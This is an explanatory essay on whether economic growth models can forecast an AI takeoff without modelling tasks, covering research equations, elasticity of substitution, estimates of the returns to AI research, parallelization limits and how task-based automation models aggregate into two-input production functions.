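# Can economic growth models forecast an AI takeoff without modelling tasks?

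## What is an AI takeoff, and what kinds of model forecast it?

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence, and possibly economic growth, speeds up sharply because AI helps to produce more AI and more output. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) prefers the looser term recursive self-improvement, which covers any loop in which AI helps to build its successor, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fade.

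A second loop runs through the wider economy, where machines make goods that include more machines. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe capital that can "self-replicate" when AI automates production and "self-improve" when AI automates research. Either loop could run largely without the other. The narrowest case forecasters study is the software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

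Most economists find the idea of sharply faster growth odd, since output per person in industrialised countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for about two centuries. Trammell and Korinek reply that the world's growth rate has clearly risen over longer periods, so its recent constancy need not last.

### Whether, how fast, in what shape and when

Forecasters want four different things from a model of takeoff, and a model can be good for one of them and useless for another. The simplest equation in Ord's paper is enough to pull them apart:

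change in A per year = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly today's capability feeds into tomorrow's progress. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that much of the literature gives to something else, the returns to research.)

Whether growth accelerates without limit depends on p alone. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, that percentage falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the percentage increases as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Trammell and Korinek work through the case where p is 2. If the first doubling of A takes one period, the next takes half a period and the one after that a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two periods. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite.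 The usual view is that the equation stops fitting reality before then, perhaps after fitting well for a long time.

The speed of growth also depends on k. Doubling k halves the time that A needs to reach any given level, but it cannot turn a fading process into an explosive one. A proof that growth will explode therefore doesn't show how many years it will take. Measuring the speed of a takeoff also requires a start and an end point, and authors choose different ones. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "takeoff" only for what follows the first superhuman AI researcher. A "three-year takeoff"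 would be a very different forecast under the two definitions.

Takeoffs also differ in shape. Growth can be exponential, faster than exponential, or a burst that fades. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide the faster-than-exponential cases into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Ord's simple equation goes from exponential growth to Type II with nothing in between, but he shows that this is a result of the equation's form. Replacing A^p with A × log(A) gives growth that outruns every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. The term "explosive growth" is also ambiguous. In growth theory it means growth whose rate keeps rising, while some forecasters use it for any output growth above 30% a year, and an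 economy could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Forecasting when a takeoff will start is mostly a matter of measurement, because a forecaster has to know where on the curve the world is today. Kwa's model forecasts that AI will probably have automated more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. It makes this forecast without modelling what happens afterwards, when AIs become better researchers than any human.

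### Ovens, bakers and the elasticity of substitution

Most takeoff models use tools from growth economics. The basic one is the production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. A bakery, for example, turns labour (bakers) and capital (ovens and mixers) into loaves. If it spends part of its income on more ovens, next year's capital equals this year's plus the new purchases, minus whatever wears out. Economists call this capital accumulation. Because capital can grow along with output but the number of bakers cannot, growth depends heavily on how useful an extra oven is without an extra baker.

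The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures exactly that: how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, if ovens become 1% cheaper relative to bakers, a cost-conscious bakery raises its ratio of ovens to bakers by σ%. A CES function is a production function in which this elasticity is constant:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a is the weight on capital. Suppose the weights are equal and the bakery gets a hundred times as many ovens with the same staff. If σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no number of extra ovens would take it past double, because the scarce input limits output whenever σ is below 1. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold and keeps rising with every new oven. If σ is exactly 1, a case known as Cobb-Douglas, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a) and output rises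 tenfold.

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek say that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is no higher than 1 in today's economy. They argue that, "regardless of the microfoundation" (however one models the underlying work), the most important question is whether AI will make capital so close a substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own.

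### The research equation

The loop through research needs an equation of its own. The standard one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

change in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually stands for how good or how efficient AI software is.
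- R is research input. Jones counted human researchers; Tadepalli combines the work of people and of AI.
- δ (delta) is a scale factor for how productive research is.
- λ (lambda), at most 1, captures researchers "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the research effort to double the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the reason: a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm is worth nothing extra, so more researchers help only as far as the work divides into different useful pieces.
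- β (beta), above 0, captures ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the faster a given research effort loses its effect on the growth rate.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × R^λ / A^β. If research effort R stays constant, this rate falls as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires ever more research, and in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for this ratio across the whole economy, which would mean that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research but depends on population growth to continue, and the model takes population growth as given.

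When AI does the research, Ord treats research labour as C × A, where C is a fixed stock of computing power. This product is close to what the field calls effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Better software therefore adds research labour. Substituting C × A for R in the research equation leaves A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, which turns it into the one-line equation Ord began with. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Here r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

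### Models that start from tasks

The models described so far don't specify what the work consists of, but Joseph Zeira's 1998 model does. In it, output is the product of many tasks. A worker can perform any of them, and a unit of capital can do a task instead once someone finds a way to automate it. Aghion and colleagues show that if capital and labour go where they are most useful, the tasks combine into a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponent on capital reflects the share of tasks that machines do. In the bakery, the exponent goes up when a mixer takes over the kneading.

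Zeira's model has an awkward implication. Automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, so growth rates and capital's share of income should have risen all along, whereas for most of the twentieth century both were fairly stable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo dealt with this by letting new tasks appear as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so that tasks need each other and the slowest of them hold back the total. Call the automation share f. Capital spreads over a fraction f of the tasks, which puts K/f on each, and workers crowd into the rest, with L/(1 − f) on each. Leaving aside a multiplier for general technical progress, output is then

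Y = [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

The tasks that people still do limit total output, however much capital there is. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or weak link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In Kwa's model of AI research, no task can substitute for another and automated tasks take almost no time, so automating a fraction f of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the pace, while a tenfold gain requires automating 90% and a hundredfold gain requires 99%.

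### How much detail does a forecast need?

A reduced-form model relates aggregate quantities directly, through a few estimated parameters. A micro-founded, or task-based, model derives those aggregates from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. To represent the arrival of AI, William Nordhaus raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and works out what follows, in a reduced-form analysis that Trammell and Korinek summarise. A task-based modeller would ask which tasks had moved from people to machines.

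The main argument for task-level detail is that automation changes parameters that an aggregate model holds fixed. In the task formula above, the weights on capital and labour depend on f, so estimating them from past data and then holding them constant leaves out the automation being studied. Tadepalli makes this point about AI research. As AI becomes able to do more research tasks, weight shifts from human labour to compute, and research capacity can rise even if the number of researchers and the amount of effective compute stay the same.

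Tadepalli also objects to measuring research as a single number. If R is a single total, then enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. But the example is stronger evidence against this way of measuring R than against aggregate models in general. Adding up the tasks in his own model gives a formula with two inputs and a weight that changes.

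Defenders of simple models reply that nobody can measure the details a complex model includes, so its results mostly reflect its author's guesses. Kwa built his eight-parameter model as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research with 33 parameters. He grants that complex models can be more accurate, but they can also be more sensitive to their assumptions, harder to understand and prone to overfitting, which means matching accidents in the data. His main example is one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubts that anyone can define task length well enough to settle the value.

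Some task modellers concede part of this. Aghion and colleagues write that whether automation outpaces the falling price of what machines make depends on detailed assumptions about how automation proceeds, and that economists do not yet know enough to choose them. So they set the path of f outside the model. Kwa's model has only eight parameters, but he describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses". Having so few parameters mainly makes the model more transparent. He can show that two of them, β and the speed at which better AI turns into more automation, drive most of the variation in his dates.

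Takeoff models range from simple to complex, and few forecasters work at either extreme. Ord's model, a single equation, is at the simple end. Growth models with several linked research sectors, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are somewhat more complex, followed by Kwa's model, which has eight parameters, and the AI Futures Model, which has 33. The most complex are large simulations that combine automation with investment and hardware, such as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025).

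Even among the simpler models, most keep one trace of tasks, the automation share f. Kwa dropped most of the AI Futures Model but kept f, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tadepalli doesn't list research tasks either, but assumes that the human share, 1 − f, shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% gain in technology. Ord's equation has no f, but he notes that writing research labour as C × A assumes that all the labour is AI labour, which is the same as setting f to 1. Jones's original equation includes only human researchers, so it in effect sets f to 0. Davidson defines takeoff as the passage from 20% of cognitive tasks automated to 100%, and an equation that fixes f at 0 or 1 cannot date the start of that passage.

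## How much can a growth equation without tasks say?

Setting f to 0 describes nearly all of economic history, so economists can check a growth equation without machine labour against a very long record. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used population figures from one million BC onwards. His model combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology on a fixed amount of land leads to more people but leaves them no richer, because population grows until income per person falls back to the level where births just replace deaths. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

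Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

change in N per year = c × N²

Here N is population and c is a constant. This is Ord's one-line equation with p equal to 2, so N goes to infinity at a finite date. The equation fits most of the record surprisingly well. Kremer's table begins with 125,000 people and growth of 0.0003% a year. In the year 1 there were 170 million people and growth was about 0.06%; by 1900 there were 1.6 billion people and growth was 0.8%. The early figures are rough, but the growth rate clearly rose. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in both technology and population.

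The acceleration doesn't depend on the exponent being exactly 2. Kremer tried a version of Jones's research equation in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of N, so population still grows much faster than exponentially.

This pattern broke after the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2% a year with 3 billion people alive. By the 1980s there were about 4.5 billion people, and Kremer's simple model predicted growth of nearly 3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.8%. His fuller model can account for this because population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise slowly, and above a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer. An equation in N alone has no term for income. It had described almost the whole of human history,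 but it failed within a couple of decades because the link from extra output to extra people had changed.

### Labour that investment can build

AI could restore that link, since an economy can build machines out of its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against. Their main model has a research equation like the one above and a very simple production function:

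Y = A × K^b

K stands for everything that investment can increase, which includes labour once AI can substitute for workers. The exponent b determines how much output rises when K doubles and technology stays the same. Growth accelerates if b + λ/β is above 1, where λ and β are the same as in the research equation.

A common argument puts b at 1 because an economy with twice as much of everything can do the same things twice. For λ/β, Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy. With these values, doubling all inputs doubles output directly, and the doubling of research also raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises about 2.5 times while inputs only double, which leaves proportionally more to reinvest and raises the growth rate. With λ/β at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as b is above 0.68. An r of 0.32 is enough here because capital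 also accumulates, whereas better software on a fixed stock of chips needs an r above 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument doesn't require technical progress. Suppose an investor can buy an AI worker for a fixed price, and the economy saves a share s of its output. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, output eventually grows by more than 30% a year if the price is below s^(10/7) × $150,000. They estimate the price from the cost of computing hardware and a rough figure for the brain's computing power, 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, a worker would cost about $15,000 and a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is within the historical range for Western countries.

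Growth in this model is steady, so it is "explosive" only by the 30% threshold, whereas the growth rate in the increasing-returns model keeps rising. A third argument is that automating many jobs within a few years would lift output in a burst. The size of that burst depends on how quickly f rises, which cannot be calculated from an equation without tasks.

They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against confidence in the figure. Regulation, scarce land or scarce energy could hold AI back, and the calculation applies growth models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. In the theory's favour, semi-endogenous growth explains both the long acceleration and its end, when population growth slowed. But both models assume that AI can substitute for workers across most of the economy, and neither can show whether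 that is happening.

### Do the aggregate data show substitution?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. For him, the key question is how easily information technology can substitute for conventional inputs. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of his simulations, in which the amount of labour is constant, technical progress makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, because with an elasticity above 1, production gradually comes to depend more on the improving capital and less on the fixed labour.

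An economy on such a path should show certain symptoms, and Nordhaus listed six:

- capital substitutes easily for labour (an elasticity above 1)
- productivity growth speeds up
- capital's share of income rises
- the ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an increasing rate
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital
- more productivity growth escapes the official statistics

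By the blog post's count, the best estimates for four of the six had the wrong sign. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and kept that conclusion when he published the paper in 2021.

The latest update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, covers data up to July 2026. It follows 12 indicators and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six are neutral, among them the growth rates of output, total productivity and output per hour of work. Four give mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. Only capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets give strong evidence.

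Those two verdicts are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds that trend flat at its 2010 level, and simulates how far the series might drift by chance. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, so an old upward trend can pass the test simply by continuing. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical trends.

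The update also leaves out the test that Nordhaus cared about most. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is no longer clear in theory whether the ratio should rise or fall. If capital drives growth by itself, each machine may produce more and the ratio may fall. The remaining tests can show that a takeoff has reached the wider economy, but they are a poor early warning of one that starts inside a few AI laboratories.

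### Compute times efficiency

A software intelligence explosion could begin without changing any of those statistics, since it needs no new factories or chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, one AI researcher runs on a fixed amount of hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers.

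Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. If the number of papers needed rises by half each time, the next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If the number of papers instead triples each time, from two to six to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling grows faster than the number of researchers, so the dividing line is where that work exactly doubles each time.

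The research equation gives the same result in general form. If AI labour equals compute times efficiency, C × A, then A grows at the rate δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get shorter exactly when r = λ/β is above 1.

For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, the exponent p = 1 + λ − β is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, all the doublings together take 6/(1 − 0.933) months, so A reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. The acceleration is gentle for most of that time. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 3.7 years, compared with five years if every doubling took six months.

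Small changes in the parameters move the date a long way. In every row below, the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 14.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | never |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 4.6 |

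Raising β by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.55, nearly doubles the wait. The second and last rows have the same r but different dates, because r alone determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ. A forecaster who has measured only the ratio λ/β, even perfectly, therefore cannot give a date.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, if they assume that the returns to research are the same whoever does it. If research effort grows by 10% a year and software improves by 12%, r is 1.2. Epoch AI made estimates of this kind for several types of software, using the number of researchers in a field as the measure of effort. Forethought gives the central values:

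- computer vision: 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4
- sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error: 1.6
- computer chess: 0.8
- solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem: 3.5
- linear programming, a method of optimisation: 1.1

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it is the closest of these to frontier AI. But the data measure how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance, and AI research also produces abilities that no earlier program had. Counting these new abilities raises r. Limited computing power for experiments lowers it, because a larger AI workforce would have to share the same chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports two estimates of r that allow for such adjustments. Davidson and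 Tom Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, while Eth and Davidson consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

The range of r from 0.4 to 3.6 covers very different futures. If λ stays at 0.6 and the first doubling of A still takes six months, A becomes infinite in just under two years when r is 3.6. With an r of 0.4, each doubling takes almost twice as long as the last, and A is only about 19 times its starting level after seven and a half years.

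More data of the same kind may not narrow this uncertainty much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and points out that the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. For example, a calculation based on headcount will count a doubling of researchers as a doubling of effort even if their average quality falls.

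Even if we knew r precisely, we would still need to know how fast progress starts. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. For illustration, they suppose that full automation cuts the doubling time for software as a whole to one month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. In the worked example above, r is 1.2, so progress accelerates, but it starts more slowly and the first-year gain is only about fourfold. Over a year or two, the starting speed can easily affect the total gain more than whether progress accelerates or slows.

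(Eth and Davidson's doubling times ignore stepping on toes, which amounts to setting λ to 1. They note that a more realistic value would bring every path closer to steady exponential growth.)

Hardware looks more favourable to acceleration. For chip design, Davidson and colleagues begin with a recent r of about 5. They cut it to 3 because human thinking is only part of what goes into hardware research, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lower it to about 4 because ideas are running out. Each adjustment is a defensible judgement, but the estimate varies by a factor of two along the way. They put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 65% for chip design alone, about 80% for chip production alone, where robots would build the factories, and about 90% when software, chip design and chip production all feed back together. These figures exclude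 regulation and other human obstacles.

### Does the asymptote depend on the formula?

All of these dates assume that progress depends on a power of A. Ord asks what happens without that assumption. If the change in A per year is some function f(A), each small gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), and the total time needed to reach infinity is

∫ 1/f(A) dA, from the starting level of A upwards without limit

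A becomes infinite at a finite date only if all its doublings together take a finite amount of time. They do if A increases at a rate of A^p with p above 1, but not if the rate is A × log(A). In the second case, A's proportional growth rate is log(A), which rises by the same amount with every doubling. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit.

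Growth without an asymptote can be faster at first than growth with one. If the A × log(A) equation starts at A = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, A grows a millionfold in a little over two years. The worked example with p = 1.1 takes more than five and a half years to grow as much, although it reaches infinity in finite time. A forecaster interested in the first millionfold gain would learn very little from knowing which curve has the asymptote.

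Ord suggests that the logarithm might arise from spillovers among AI researchers. If there are A researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive because of the others' work, their combined output might grow like A × log(A). But he says this form would be just an interesting footnote by itself. He admits that it covers only a narrow range of cases, and that growth would no longer follow it if researchers duplicated a little of each other's work ("stepping on toes").

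Ord's argument about time is a stronger objection. A differential equation lets each improvement feed back instantly, whereas a real AI system has to finish training before it can help build its successor. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is fixed, A cannot become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. The A² equation reaches infinity in continuous time, but with fixed steps it produces finite growth that is still far faster than exponential.

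A can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and A grows without limit as the generations pass. Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985, in which AIs doing research double computing speeds, so they think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. Huge gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no asymptote even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, adding just 1/n to A each time is enough to produce one.

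Researchers disagree about whether generation times could shrink towards zero. Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms would also shorten training runs, which would let progress keep accelerating. Ord expects these time savings to run out. The feedback loops he considers range from decades (developing a successor to today's chip-making machines) to months (finding a better way to train a model) to seconds (changing the software around a model). The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he thinks their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

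With a floor on generation time and a constant percentage gain per generation, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast exponential. Eventually it levels off as A approaches some ceiling. In the worked example, each doubling takes only three months after the first thousandfold gain. If training a new model takes about that long, the continuous equation stops being a good guide around then, 3.7 years in, and the date of the asymptote has little meaning. The forecast for the first few doublings hardly changes.

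Whether A becomes infinite depends on f(A) at every level of A, including levels nobody has observed, so Ord concludes that local measurements of r can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula. If monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 points a month, A would stay finite on every date, even though the series might look like the approach to an asymptote. He still counts an r above 1 as some evidence of acceleration, and suggests also tracking how r changes and how far generation times can fall.

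Another problem is that A stands for efficiency, so the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour, and infinite labour need not mean unlimited ability. Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening, as the average time between a system's mistakes does when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord stresses that none of this makes AI progress slow or safe. A constant tenfold speed-up would still pack a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

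### Limits to parallel research

Much of the extra labour in these models comes from running more copies of an AI at once. The parameter λ allows for some waste, but if λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by about 50%, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress today. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

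Trammell addresses this by adding a second limit to the research equation. Useful research effort is set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. He gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of such technology, since they let one project productively use more computing power at once.

What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI software as a whole, progress explodes later than the usual model predicts. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion with fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

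AI research has steps that more AI copies cannot shorten. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't finish any single run sooner. Copies also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to do this much better than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they write. That could bring a large one-time gain. In the worked example, though, the effective number of researchers grows a thousandfold in under four years, and all of them would need useful, separate work.

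Nobody has a good estimate of how fast this limit can rise. Trammell thinks historical data contain little information about it, because a shortage of researchers usually held technology back before a shortage of ways to organise them did. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools can move the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

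## What is lost when a model of tasks is reduced to an aggregate one?

A growth equation can avoid tasks by fixing the automation share f at 0 or 1. A forecaster who wants an equally simple equation for the years when f is between those values has to add the tasks up. The algebra for this is exact and short enough to show where information is lost.

### From many tasks to two inputs

Aghion and colleagues treat the economy as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. If T_i is the amount done of task i, total output is

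Y = [∫ T_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

In the automated fraction f, one unit of capital does one unit of a task. In the rest, one worker does. All tasks are equally productive and none can easily replace another, so output is highest when capital and labour each spread evenly over the tasks they do. The integral then contains only two amounts, K/f and L/(1 − f), which gives the task formula in the first section. Collecting the powers of f turns that formula into

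Y = [f^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − f)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function of capital and labour, much like the bakery's. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, is the elasticity between tasks, and the tasks otherwise appear only in the two weights, which depend on f. On any given date, anyone who knows f gets the same output from this formula as from the full list of tasks. But automation changes both weights, and the formula contains no information about next year's f.

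If σ is exactly 1, the same steps lead to a Cobb-Douglas function. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, write it as

Y = B × (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1−f)

where B reflects how productive people and machines are at their tasks. As in Zeira's model, the automation share is the exponent on capital. Doubling capital raises output by 41% if f is 0.5 and by 87% if f is 0.9. The exponent also affects growth in the long run. If general technology improves by g a year and the economy invests a constant share of its output, Aghion and colleagues show that output per worker grows at g/(1 − f). With g at 1%, that is 2% a year when machines do half the tasks and 10% a year when they do nine tenths.

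People and machines are each better at some tasks than at others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for this. Adding up the tasks still gives a CES function, but its weights now depend on which tasks machines have taken over as well as on f. If a machine does a task only slightly more cheaply than a worker, automating the task adds almost nothing to output, although it can lower wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". A forecaster who knows only that f has risen by ten points therefore cannot work out how much that has raised output.

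An aggregate model also absorbs firms' internal organisation into its parameters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), each firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so it can't replace a missing worker with an extra machine. Under some further assumptions, the economy as a whole still has a CES production function, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1. The substitution comes from the mix of firms. If AI allowed firms to combine jobs in a new way, an economist with only aggregate data would see the parameters change but not why.

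### A hundred times the machines

An example shows how large the movement can be. Let σ be 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and let there be one unit of human labour and X units of machine labour. The formula becomes

output = 1/(f²/X + (1 − f)²)

When machines do half the tasks (f = 0.5) and the amount of machine labour, X, is 1, output is 2. Raising X to 100 increases output to about 3.96, but output can't exceed 4 however large X gets, because people still do half the tasks. If f also rises to 0.9, output at X = 100 is about 55.

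| Machine labour X | Output if f = 0.5 | Output if f = 0.9 | Output if f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | 93 | 926 |
| unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

For the top row, the formula with f = 0.9 and X = 1 gives an output of only 1.2, as if automation had made the economy poorer. Tadepalli, who derives the same function for AI research, shows that it applies only while f is no higher than X/(L + X). Beyond that point, machines are spread so thinly that output is higher if people return to some of the automated tasks, and it equals L + X. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same choice in terms of cost, with firms giving each task to whichever input does it more cheaply. So a machine's ability to do a task is not enough to change output.

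The bottom row depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli's general formula for the ceiling on output is L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives 10,000 here when f is 0.99. If σ were 0, the ceiling would be L/(1 − f), the speed-up formula in Kwa's model, and would be only 100 for the same automation share.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the weights when f is 0.5 and then holds them fixed. The forecast for X = 100 is 3.96. If f has risen to 0.9, the forecast is too low by a factor of 14.

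Fitting the equation to newer data can produce an error in the other direction. If the forecaster sees output rise from 2 to 55 and keeps the weights on people and machines equal, the elasticity that fits is about 1.8, even though the elasticity between tasks is still 0.5. When X reaches 10,000, the refitted equation predicts an output of more than 4,000, but actual output will be 99 if automation has stopped at 90%.

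This also complicates Nordhaus's search for a singularity in economic statistics, since he treated an elasticity above 1 as one of the symptoms. Capital's share of income, another of his symptoms, is even harder to interpret. In the example, it starts at 50%. A hundredfold increase in machine labour alone cuts it to 1%, because whatever machines make becomes very cheap. Automation then raises it to 45%, so it ends slightly lower than it started even though output has grown 28-fold. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between automation, which raises capital's share, and capital accumulation, which lowers it when σ is below 1.

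Many aggregate models represent AI as better capital, which can mislead. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below 1 in the task formula, automation acts like a rise in the productivity of labour and a fall in the productivity of capital, because the same machines must cover more tasks. In the example, moving f from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same effect as making workers 25 times as productive and machines about 70% less productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that automation cannot be expressed as a combination of improvements to the two inputs. This is consistent with the first result, because the fall in capital's productivity is not an improvement.

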